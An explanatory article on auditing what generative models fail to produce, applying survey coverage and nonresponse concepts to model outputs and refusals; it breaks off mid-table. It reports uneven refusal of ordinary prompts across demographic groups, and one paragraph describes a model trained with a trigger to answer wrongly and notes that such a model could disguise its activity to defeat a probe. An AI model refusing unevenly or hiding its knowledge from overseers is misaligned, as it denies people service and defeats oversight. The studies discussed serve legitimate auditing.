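# Auditing what a generative model fails to represent or produce

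## What it means for a generative model to leave something out

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as pictures, prose or computer code. People mostly judge such a model by looking at its outputs. They can spot a hand with six fingers or a false date this way, but no single output can show that the model never draws a particular animal or always skips a particular topic. An omission is a property of everything the model might produce, and an evaluator only ever has a finite sample.

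A generative model assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a spaniel once and a heron the next time. The *output distribution* is this set of probabilities, and it depends on both the prompts and the sampling settings, which must be stated. The *target distribution* is the one the outputs ought to match. A model leaves something out when the target distribution gives that thing a real share of the probability but the output distribution gives it little or none.

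### Three kinds of generative model

Much of the early worry about missing outputs concerned the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a *latent input*, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator takes real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. With unlimited capacity, the generator ends up reproducing the training distribution exactly, but Goodfellow and colleagues warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different latent inputs to the same output. A GAN also has no explicit formula for the probability of a given image, so an evaluator can draw samples from it but cannot directly calculate how likely a particular picture of a heron is.

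Diffusion models work by removing noise. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), training adds random noise to an image step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise so that it can undo each step. Generation starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. A text-to-image system such as Stable Diffusion also converts the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts or images, and uses it to guide the denoising. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the result. Stronger guidance usually gives images that fit the prompt better but vary less, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) describe in *How I Met Your Bias*.

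A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score s, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s/T), where T is the *temperature*. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be in context. Suppose the next word is "dog" with probability 0.50, "cat" 0.30, "horse" 0.15 and "otter" 0.05 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them, which reduces the probability of "otter" from 5% to about 0.7%. *Top-p sampling* removes some tokens entirely, keeping only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it under the name nucleus sampling. With p at 0.9, the set is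 "dog", "cat" and "horse", and the probability of "otter" becomes exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that people accept this because the long tail of unlikely tokens contains a lot of nonsense, and sampling from it makes text incoherent. But the tail also contains sensible, less common words such as "otter".

### Support, mode dropping and mode collapse

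The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. A *mode*, loosely, is a kind of output where probability is concentrated. Suppose a target distribution contains ten kinds of animal in equal shares, and a generator never produces otters or tapirs, produces dogs half the time, and splits the other half evenly among the remaining seven kinds, at about 7% each. The absence of otters and tapirs is *mode dropping*, in which whole kinds of example in the target are missing, or nearly missing, from the output. The excess of dogs is *mode collapse*, in which the output is concentrated in a few kinds. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a generator produces a single sample repeatedly.

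Dropping some kinds and crowding into another often occur together, because probability taken from one kind has to go to others, but either can occur alone. If there are ten kinds, a generator that draws eight of them in equal shares has dropped two without crowding into any one. A generator that draws dogs half the time and the other nine kinds at 5 or 6% each has crowded into dogs without dropping anything.

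Support alone distinguishes these cases poorly. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a new coverage score, defines recall as the probability that a real example lies in the generator's support. The ten-animal generator scores 0.8, and it would still score 0.8 if it drew dogs 90% of the time, as long as it sometimes drew each of the other seven kinds. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) ran a similar experiment with handwritten digits, replacing more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard precision and recall scores did not change until the other nine digits were gone. The definition of mode dropping therefore has to include modes that are nearly missing.

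Papers use these terms differently. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) treats mode dropping and mode collapse as the same thing. In *PacGAN* (2017), a generator has mode collapse if some set of outputs has probability at least δ under the target and at most ε under the generator, where ε < δ. Otters and tapirs together form such a set, with δ = 0.2 and ε = 0, so mode collapse in *PacGAN* includes what this section calls dropping. *PacGAN* calls the surplus of dogs "mode augmentation". *CADMA* uses mode dropping only for regions that the generator covers too thinly and counts total absences separately. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) uses the similar term "model collapse" for a different problem, the decline that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of the last.

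### Missing relative to what

The ten-animal example specified a target, but real audits have to choose one, and the choice can determine whether the audit finds an omission. The five common choices are the training data, a population in the world, the set of valid answers, another model, and an earlier version of the same model.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender, and compared the results with the model's training images. An automatic classifier labeled about 10% of the generated engineers female, while the figure was 25% among training images whose captions mentioned an engineer. This apparent loss of female engineers disappears when the comparison is limited to training images whose captions, like the prompts, didn't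 mention gender, because only 10% of the engineers in those images were female. This subset has a smaller share of women because caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected (68% of the captions for female mechanics did so, compared with 30% for male mechanics). Across all the occupations, matching the captions to the prompts in this and other ways reduced the average exaggeration of gender imbalance from 12.6 percentage points to 4.4.

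Comparing a model's output with a population statistic measures something different. If women hold a larger share of engineering jobs than they make up in generated pictures of engineers, the pictures underrepresent them, whatever the training data contained. But Roos and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't show whether the model worsened an imbalance or only copied one.

The set of valid answers differs from both, because it fixes which outputs are acceptable without fixing how often each should appear. Eight prime numbers lie below 20, and there is no obvious reason a model asked to name one should name all eight equally often. A drop in variety is a loss only if the missing outputs were valid. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared successive versions of the open language model Olmo 3. Later versions gave less varied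 answers, partly because they made fewer mistakes. When the comparison included only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on a programming test; variety among errors accounted for the rest.

Comparisons between models need no description of the world, which makes them convenient but weak. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had language models of several sizes write stories that began "Once upon a time", and measured how much the settings, characters, genres and other features varied. Among base models, which have had only the first, general phase of training, the larger ones told more varied stories. Among the versions adapted to follow instructions, the larger ones told less varied stories than both the smaller ones and their own base models. Neither comparison shows that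 the base models or the smaller models had the right range.

### Where a subject can be lost

Suppose an evaluator finds that a language model rarely produces anything about same-sex marriage. The omission could have arisen at any of several stages, from collecting text from the web to displaying the model's output.

A model may leave something out because it never reached the training data. The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built in 2019 from a single month's snapshot of the web and used to train the language model T5. One of their filters discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, first drawn up to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without that filter and found that it had removed about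 30 million of 395 million documents, and roughly a fifth of the text. They sorted a random 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual; others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Among documents that mentioned an identity, those mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of 50 documents containing "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage and dating.

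The filter also removed some dialects more than others. Using a statistical model of dialect, Dodge and colleagues estimated that it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. These are the study's best-known figures, but the blocklist explains only part of why African American English is so scarce in the finished corpus. The dialect made up 0.07% of the corpus, and restoring the removed 42% would raise that only to about 0.1%. Most of the gap must therefore come from who publishes on the web, what the crawler collected, the other filters, or the dialect model's own errors. Just over half of the pages were hosted in the United States, while India, which has many tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States did, though a server's location is a rough guide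 to an author's. The filtering and dialect figures also describe a corpus rather than a model. Dodge and colleagues did test whether one model trained on C4 favored some ethnic groups over others in its answers, but they did not test their prediction that removing text from and about minorities would make models perform poorly on it.

Similar filtering continues. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German language model, lists recent corpora that still use C4-style rules and blocklists of web addresses, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that newer quality filters also exclude minority dialects and whole topics. Some exclusions are deliberate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content from the training text, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons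 so that the model would durably lack that knowledge.

Even if pages on same-sex marriage get into the training data, a model can still fail to learn them, and how easily this happens depends on what the training penalizes. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites theoretical work that traces mode dropping partly to an objective that penalizes implausible outputs heavily and the omission of plausible ones only mildly. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* found that a generator of church scenes dropped people, cars and fences, although its training photographs contained them. The training objective for language models has the opposite emphasis. The penalty for each training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A language model is therefore unlikely to omit a subject entirely if its data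 contain it, though it may learn a rare one poorly.

Post-training, the later phase that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, can take away more. Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of Olmo 3 from the same base model and found that each kept only a little over a third of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. One line had learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, and its variety fell by 78% on questions about contested values. Such a model would still discuss same-sex marriage, but it would say a narrower range of things about it. But the measure probably overstates the loss of opinions, because pairs of that model's answers still contradicted each other fairly often even as their wording became more alike.

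Sampling settings can also change what a model produces, even when the model itself stays the same. Roos and colleagues asked the same version of Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer and varied only the number of denoising steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women ranged from about one portrait in twenty to about one in eighty. In text, top-p sampling can exclude an unusual opinion, as it excluded the otter. Finally, a provider may add separate filters that block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Someone who uses the model only through the provider's website sees the combined effect of every stage, with no indication of which one caused an omission.

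### Cannot, rarely does, declines

A sample with no otters in it fits three different states of affairs. The model may be unable to produce one. It may be able to but almost never do so. Or it may decline, having learned to withhold the thing when asked. (Survey statisticians make a related distinction between people a survey could never reach, who cause coverage error, and people it reached who gave no answer, who cause nonresponse.)

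A model that repeatedly fails to produce something may still be able to produce it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models definitions and asked for the word. Given a definition of "unilateralism", one model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. Told that the word began with u, it produced "unilateralism" in 20 samples out of 20. Across all the English words that a model had missed 21 times, supplying the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points more than trying again did. Xia and colleagues note that 20 samples without the word are compatible with a probability as high as 14% of producing it on each attempt. The first letter also narrows the search, as they concede, so a model might be working the word out rather than retrieving it, but it can produce the word in either case.

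Larger samples do not close the gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports questions that a model failed to answer correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though it could rank the right answer above every wrong one. Similar failures are common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested leading models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models could complete 95 to 98% of the facts when shown the original surrounding text, but they could not reliably recall 25 to 33% from ordinary questions unless allowed to reason first.

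Declining is hardest to recognize when the output contains no open refusal. Open refusals are visible, but *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes those due to missing knowledge from those made for safety, and only the latter withhold anything. A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly unless a trigger was present, then used its internal activity to identify which option it represented as correct. This method identified the hidden answer 85% of the time, against 30% for questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. In models that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove specific knowledge, the method's accuracy fell to that lower level. Its use in an audit is limited because a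 model trained to disguise its internal activity can defeat it, and because light retraining can restore some of what unlearning seemed to erase.

Each condition therefore needs its own test. No number of samples that lack a subject can prove that a model is unable to produce it, so an evaluator has to search for it directly, for instance by taking a real photograph and looking for an internal input that makes the generator reproduce it. A language model's softmax gives every string some probability, so an output is strictly impossible only when truncation such as top-p or an outside filter excludes it. People who say a language model "cannot" produce something usually mean that it never learned the subject. Rarity is a matter of degree, so an evaluator measures it by estimating a probability, either from larger samples or, where the model exposes its probabilities, by reading them directly.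 When a model declines, more samples of the same prompt mostly produce more of the same refusals. It is more useful to keep the subject and change the conditions, by rephrasing the prompt, testing the version of the model from before post-training, or examining the model's internal activity.

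## Applying survey coverage error and nonresponse to models

Survey statisticians have a similar problem, because they have answers only from the people who responded and must work out how much everyone else's answers would have changed the result. Over several decades they have developed a framework called *total survey error*, which lists the errors that can enter at each step of producing an estimate. Much of it applies to generative models, though some parts fit badly.

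### From a population to an estimate

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of a country's adults support a new tax. The country's adults are the *target population*. Nobody has a complete list of them, so the pollster uses the best available substitute, the *sampling frame*, such as a population register or a set of telephone numbers. Adults missing from the frame can't enter the sample, and if their views differ from everyone else's, the result has *coverage error*. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) quotes a standard textbook's remark that this error "exists before the sample is drawn".

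The pollster then draws a sample from the frame. A different draw would have given a slightly different result, and a published margin of error describes this *sampling error*. Some of the people chosen never reply (*unit nonresponse*), and others reply but skip a question (*item nonresponse*). Finally, the pollster gives extra weight to respondents from groups with too few replies. A mistake in this weighting is *adjustment error*.

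All of these errors concern who ends up in the data. Measurement error makes the recorded answers wrong, as when respondents misremember or give the socially acceptable answer, or when coders misclassify responses. A larger sample reliably reduces only sampling error.

The standard example of these errors is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The American magazine polled 10 million people about that year's presidential election, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with more than 60% of the vote. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, presents the poll as a case of coverage error, because the magazine took its names from its own readers, telephone lists and club membership lists, where poorer voters were scarce. But it also cites research that blames nonresponse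 for most of the error, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to post a ballot.

### How large the bias is

The size of the coverage error follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the target population outside the frame. The true mean is a weighted average of the two groups:

true mean = (1 − u) × covered mean + u × uncovered mean

A perfect survey of everyone on the frame would find the covered mean. Subtracting the true mean from it leaves

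coverage bias = u × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

Suppose an online poll cannot reach the 20% of adults who don't use the internet, and that 70% of adults online support a tax but only 30% of those offline do. The poll's estimate is 0.70. The true figure is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, so the bias is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.08. If the two groups held the same views, there would be no bias, however many people the poll couldn't reach. Calculating the bias requires knowing the level of support among offline adults, and the poll contains no data on it.

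If some people always reply and the rest never do, the same formula gives the nonresponse bias, with nonrespondents in place of the uncovered. More realistically, each person has some probability of replying, the *response propensity*, and the bias is approximately

nonresponse bias ≈ Cov(propensity, outcome) / mean propensity

The covariance, Cov, is the average of propensity times outcome, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when people with higher outcomes are more likely to reply. Suppose half of all adults support the tax, and supporters reply 30% of the time and opponents 20%. The mean propensity is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.025, so the bias is 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.10, and measured support is 60% instead of 50%. Doubling both reply rates, to 60% and 40%, would leave the result at 60%. A higher response rate helps only if it brings the two groups'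 rates proportionally closer together.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced the propensity with a record of what happened: R is 1 for everyone whose answer is in the data and 0 for everyone else. This makes the formula exact, and it can then take the form

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between R and the outcome across the whole population. f is n/N, the number of people in the data divided by the number in the population, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Random sampling works because chance alone decides who gets into the data, which keeps ρ at around 1/√N. When people select themselves, nothing keeps ρ that small, and the error disappears only as f approaches 1.

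Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and voting for Donald Trump. Even a correlation this small would produce an error of roughly 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, if 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) reported their choice. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate. Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", because the usual formula would give the 2.3 million replies a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

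Ordinary polls have a milder version of the problem. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman found that the total error of US election polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what the reported margins implied. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) recounts this finding but cautions that the doubling doesn't generalize, since small, carefully designed random samples tend to have less total error than very large self-selected ones. Meng's identity assumes that the recorded answers are correct, and *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the correlation ρ therefore gives no information about measurement error.

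### Why answers are missing, and when weighting helps

Whether a pollster can correct for missing answers depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using a classification that goes back to Donald Rubin. Suppose some people leave a question about income blank.

- The answers are *missing completely at random* if the blanks have nothing to do with the people or their incomes, for instance because a printer dropped the question from a random batch of forms.
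- They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if the chance of a blank depends only on things the pollster has recorded. Young people might skip the question more often, but the ones who skip it earn much the same as the ones who answer.
- They are *missing not at random* if the chance of a blank depends on the missing income itself, even after taking account of everything recorded, as when high earners of every age skip the question.

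A pollster cannot use the collected data to distinguish the last two cases, because that would require the missing incomes. The pollster has to assume one case or collect some of the missing answers.

Weighting deals with the middle case. Suppose young and older adults each make up half of the population, but 20% and 80% of the respondents. Each young respondent counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and each older one 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times. If 70% of the young respondents and 30% of the older ones support the tax, the raw result is 38% and the weighted result is 50%. The weighted result is right as long as the young people who replied resemble the young people who didn't.

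If no young people replied, the weight would be 0.5 / 0, and there would be no answers to apply it to. Sarig and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about North America but surveys only people in the United States. Weighting is unlikely to make those respondents represent Canadians, however much background information the survey collects. Any figure for the missing group must come from an assumption about it or from new data.

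### Finding the people a survey missed

A second list, compiled independently, can reveal how many people the first one missed. Suppose the first list has n1 = 800 people, the second has n2 = 500, and m = 400 people are on both. The first list therefore contains 400 of the 500 people on the second, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of everyone else, the population is 800 / 0.8 = 1,000. In general,

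estimated population = n1 × n2 / m

Statisticians call this a *dual-system estimate*. The two lists contain 900 different people, so the estimate includes 100 who are on neither list. Ecologists use the same formula to count animals and call it capture-recapture, and AI researchers have adapted it too.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. But people who avoid one count often avoid the next, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. With 440 people on both lists, for example, the formula gives 909. Failing to recognize a match has the opposite effect, since it reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. People with no chance of appearing on either list stay uncounted.

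The US Census Bureau checks its census this way. After the 2020 census it carried out a post-enumeration survey, a separate survey of households in a sample of areas, and matched the people it found to the census records. The results, which the Bureau published in 2022, put the national net undercount at 0.24%, too small to distinguish from zero. The figures for particular groups were much larger:

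| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives living on reservations | 5.64% undercount |
| Hispanic | 4.99% undercount |
| Black, alone or in combination with another race | 3.30% undercount |
| White, not Hispanic, no other race | 1.64% overcount |
| Asian, alone or in combination with another race | 2.62% overcount |

The national total was nearly right because the overcounts offset the undercounts. The survey left out people in dormitories, nursing homes and prisons, so it does not measure how well the census counted them.

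### The same errors in an audit of a model

Sen and colleagues extended parts of this framework from surveys to *digital traces*, the posts, likes and page views that people leave online. A researcher who studies a country through a social network uses the platform as the sampling frame, which excludes anyone in the country who isn't on the platform. Sometimes the researcher can collect every post on the platform, which eliminates sampling error but doesn't reduce coverage error.

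More recent work concerns *synthetic respondents*, language models that answer survey questions in the character of a described person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes TS2E, a 2026 framework for tracing errors in these simulations to the design stages that produce them. In *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) used the total survey error framework to assess the uses of AI in surveys.

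Researchers have also measured coverage in models. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured the distance from each real respondent's full set of answers to the nearest model-generated set. On two US social surveys, none of the six language models they tested reached human-level coverage. In the main comparison, all six did worse than a crude baseline that draws each answer independently from the overall percentages for that question. A model can match the percentages for each question and still produce no respondents who resemble a large part of the public.

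These projects study how well a model can stand in for people. The table below extends the framework to auditing what the model itself fails to produce. The ideas of treating platforms as frames and assessing coverage among synthetic respondents come from the work above. The table also treats refusals as unit nonresponse, partial answers as item nonresponse, and a second set of prompts as a second list. These are analogies constructed for auditing, not an established standard.

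| In a survey | In an audit of a model | Example: which animals appear in a model's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The target distribution | The animals in a collection of published children's stories |
| Sampling frame | The prompts, and every output they can produce under the sampling settings | Fifty differently worded requests for a story about an animal |
| Coverage error | Part of the target lies beyond the reach of every prompt | Top-p sampling always excludes the word "otter" |
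| Sample | The generated outputs | 500 stories |
| Sampling error | Batches differ by chance | One story in 1,000 features an otter, but none of these 500 does |
| Unit nonresponse | A refusal or another unusable answer | The model declines to write about a hunt |
| Item nonresponse | An answer omits a part | The prompt asks for a story and a list of its animals, and the model gives only the story |
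| Measurement error | A person or classifier mislabels an output | A classifier labels an otter as a beaver |
| Adjustment | Reweighting the outputs | The auditor gives river stories more weight, to match the published collection |
| Second list | Outputs found by an independent method | Another auditor writes a new set of prompts |

### Where the comparison strains

In a survey, the same person passes through every stage, but an auditor samples requests and looks for missing kinds of output. The propensity formula fits refusals well because each refusal belongs to a request, and each prompt has some probability of getting a usable answer. If otters never appear in the outputs, that absence doesn't belong to any single request. Sen and colleagues met a similar difficulty with digital traces, because one person may leave hundreds of posts and some records have no identifiable user. They therefore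 warn against equating users with respondents and traces with responses.

A model also has no list of possible outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts that are just 20 tokens long, so an auditor can't number them and pick some at random, and the fraction f in Meng's identity is effectively zero. The identity becomes useful again when the auditor has a finite list, such as a log of real users' requests or a *reference set*, which is a collection of real examples that stands in for the target distribution.

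Without a list to sample from, the coverage formula describes only part of the error. A pollster who draws at random from a frame gets the people on it in roughly the right proportions. A model can distort the proportions of the things it does produce, which adds another term:

total error = (model mean − covered mean) + u × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

The generator in the earlier example should draw ten kinds of animal equally, but it never draws otters or tapirs and draws dogs half the time. If four of the ten kinds are domestic, including dogs, then domestic animals should make up 40% of its output. They make up 50% of the eight kinds it does draw, so the absence of otters and tapirs accounts for 10 points of error. Their actual share of the output is about 71%, because the generator draws too many dogs, and this adds another 21 points. An auditor who attributed the whole error to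 the missing animals would therefore miss the cause of about two-thirds of it.

Two such errors can also offset each other. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a synthetic survey that puts support at 52% when the true level is 50%. The survey has too many respondents from the less supportive group, which lowers the estimate by 8 points, but the model overstates support in both groups, which raises it by 10. Weighting the groups correctly removes only the first error, so the estimate rises to 60%. Correct weights can therefore make an estimate worse, because they change the mix of groups but not what the model produces for each group.

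A survey's frame approximates a population that exists whether or not anyone polls it, whereas an auditor writes the prompts that serve as the frame. Different prompts can produce different findings, so an absence under one set of prompts may be a gap in the audit. Suchecki and Florès cite a case in which adding a country's name to the description of each synthetic respondent raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. An auditor who had left the name out might have concluded that the model had learned nothing about national differences.

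A second auditor's prompts can expose some of these gaps. If both auditors find much the same kinds of output, each has probably found most of what either could. This inference assumes that the auditors work independently, which is harder to ensure here than in a census. Two auditors who have similar backgrounds, or who get their prompts from the same language model, are likely to overlook the same subjects. Their results will then overlap more than independent results would, so the estimated number of unseen kinds will be too low.

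Measurement error may matter more than the emphasis on missing data suggests. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) linked the survey behind official US income and poverty statistics to administrative records over more than two decades. Across eighteen kinds of income and government benefit, it found that the largest source of bias was respondents who failed to report what they had received. Nonresponse mattered less. The equivalent in an audit is a classifier that overlooks otters. If otters appear in 10% of the pictures and the classifier misses three in ten of them, the audit will report 7%. If it misses them all, the audit will report none. The auditor needs to test the classifier on pictures known to contain otters before concluding anything about the generator.

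The most useful difference between auditing a model and surveying people is that an auditor can measure a prompt's refusal rate directly, by repeating the request as often as the budget allows. Pollsters have to infer each person's response propensity because they can't ask someone the same question a thousand times and treat the answers as independent draws.

Drawing more responses from a model reduces only random error. Hou and Wang consider a model that answers yes 50% of the time when the true population share is 45%. With 100 draws, a standard 95% confidence interval contains the true share 81.4% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it does so only 10.9% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong value. More draws improve the estimate of the model's own output distribution, which is often what auditors want to measure, but not the estimate of the population share.

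Even for the output distribution, new prompts usually help more than repeats. Hou and Wang derive the variance of an average over K synthetic respondents with r answers each, and the same formula applies to K prompts drawn at random from a larger set:

variance = (A + B/r) / K

Suppose A, the variance between the prompts' averages, is 0.04, and B, the average variance among repeated answers to one prompt, is 0.20. Ten repeats of each of 100 prompts give an overall average with a variance of 0.0006, while 1,000 prompts used once each give 0.00024 from the same number of generations. More repeats of the same 100 prompts could not bring the variance below 0.0004. Repeats make more sense when good prompts are hard to write, or when the auditor wants to know how the model responds to a particular prompt.

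Suchecki and Florès show that asking a model the same question repeatedly can add little variety. They gave models the profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey participants and asked them 15 of the survey's questions. In a smaller test, they put the same questions to GPT-5-mini repeatedly for the same profile. Its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers do after accounting for profile. The models also failed to reproduce the survey's nonresponse. Across 210,000 answers, the real participants refused, said they didn't know or otherwise gave no substantive answer 2,366 times, whereas GPT-5-mini gave only one answer that fitted none of the options. A complete set of answers can therefore misrepresent people who would sometimes have declined to answer. When a model does decline, Hou and Wang advise recording refusals and failures before discarding incomplete outputs, because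 analysis of the remaining answers can't show which prompts had outputs removed.

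## Refusals as missing data

Auditors who test language models for bias often delete refusals before scoring, because their instruments rate the text of an answer and "I can't assist with that request" contains very little to rate. But if a model refuses prompts about one group more often than prompts about another, deleting the refusals also removes that difference in treatment from the data.

### What one filter removed

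In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested this with two sets of 60 prompts, each about an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. The first set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and the second asked what action to take in settings such as housing assistance. Three small open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) answered two versions of each prompt, giving 360 responses per set. A filter then removed any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or was shorter than 50 characters.

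After some checking by hand, 154 refusals remained, all from Llama 3.1. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans, which left only two answers about North Koreans to score.

Kashif and colleagues scored the responses with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. The instruments were two word lists (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models that judged whether a response showed bias. Each figure in the table is the result for North Korean prompts divided by the result for American ones, so a figure above 1 means that the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

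| Instrument | First set, answers only | First set, with refusals | Second set, answers only | Second set, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | no flags | no flags |

The other three instruments could not separate the groups, because two Gemma judges flagged most responses and the toxicity classifier flagged none.

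Restoring the refusals lowered most of the ratios, so the audit found less bias against the group that got fewer answers. To see why, suppose a judge flags 30% of the answers about each of two groups and never flags a refusal. If the model answers 90 of 100 prompts about the first group and 60 of 100 about the second, the judge flags 27 responses about the first and 18 about the second.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten cases it flagged the refusal itself as unequal service. But it flagged refusals of American prompts for the same reason, and it evaluated one response at a time, so it couldn't detect which group the model refused more often. A more accurate judge would have the same problem, because the disparity only appears when someone compares the two sets of responses.

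HurtLex was only an apparent exception. Its ratios rose because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can" as an offensive word. Every refusal therefore contained a match, and short refusals scored especially high because the score adjusts for length. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included dropped to 0.77 and 0.97.

The refusal count was also sensitive to punctuation. The filter's original pattern used a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts in the second set, which used a curly one. If Kashif and colleagues had not corrected this, they would have counted 38 North Korean refusals instead of 58, and the ratio of North Korean to American refusals would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

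All the refusals came from one model with 8 billion parameters, so the study shows that a filter can hide a disparity but not how often this happens. North Korea is also a difficult test case because Llama may have been reacting to sanctions rather than nationality.

### Uneven refusals in other models

Other models also refuse unevenly. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) gave GPT-5 sentence openings such as "Women can" and "Men can". It refused 11.52% of the openings about women and 0.59% of those about men. The study excluded these refusals before scoring. *VISTA* (2026) reports refusal rates for six models that answer questions about images of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about images of Asian people and 35.4% of those about images of Black people, while four of the other models refused no more than 2.2% for any group.

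A raw gap in refusal rates between groups can come from the prompts rather than the model. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 50% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 60% of those about another, its refusal rates will be 14% and 32%. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this by calculating what each group's rate would be if all groups had the same mix of prompts. If 40% of the prompts about each group were toxic, both rates would be 23%. In their audit of 21 open models, the correction changed a group's rate by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points for Teuken, a European model. Looking only at harmless prompts also avoids the problem. On those prompts, Llama 3.1 8B, the model that refused in Kashif and colleagues' study, refused 16.3% of prompts about Jewish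 people, its highest rate for any group.

### Coverage and accuracy

Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked language models to infer people's race from their names, as social scientists often do when records don't include it. They used North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, so they knew the right answers. They reported three measures:

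- *Coverage* is the share of people who get a usable label.
- *Conditional accuracy* is the share of those labels that are correct.
- *Total accuracy* is the product of the two, the share of all people who get a correct label.

| Tool | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
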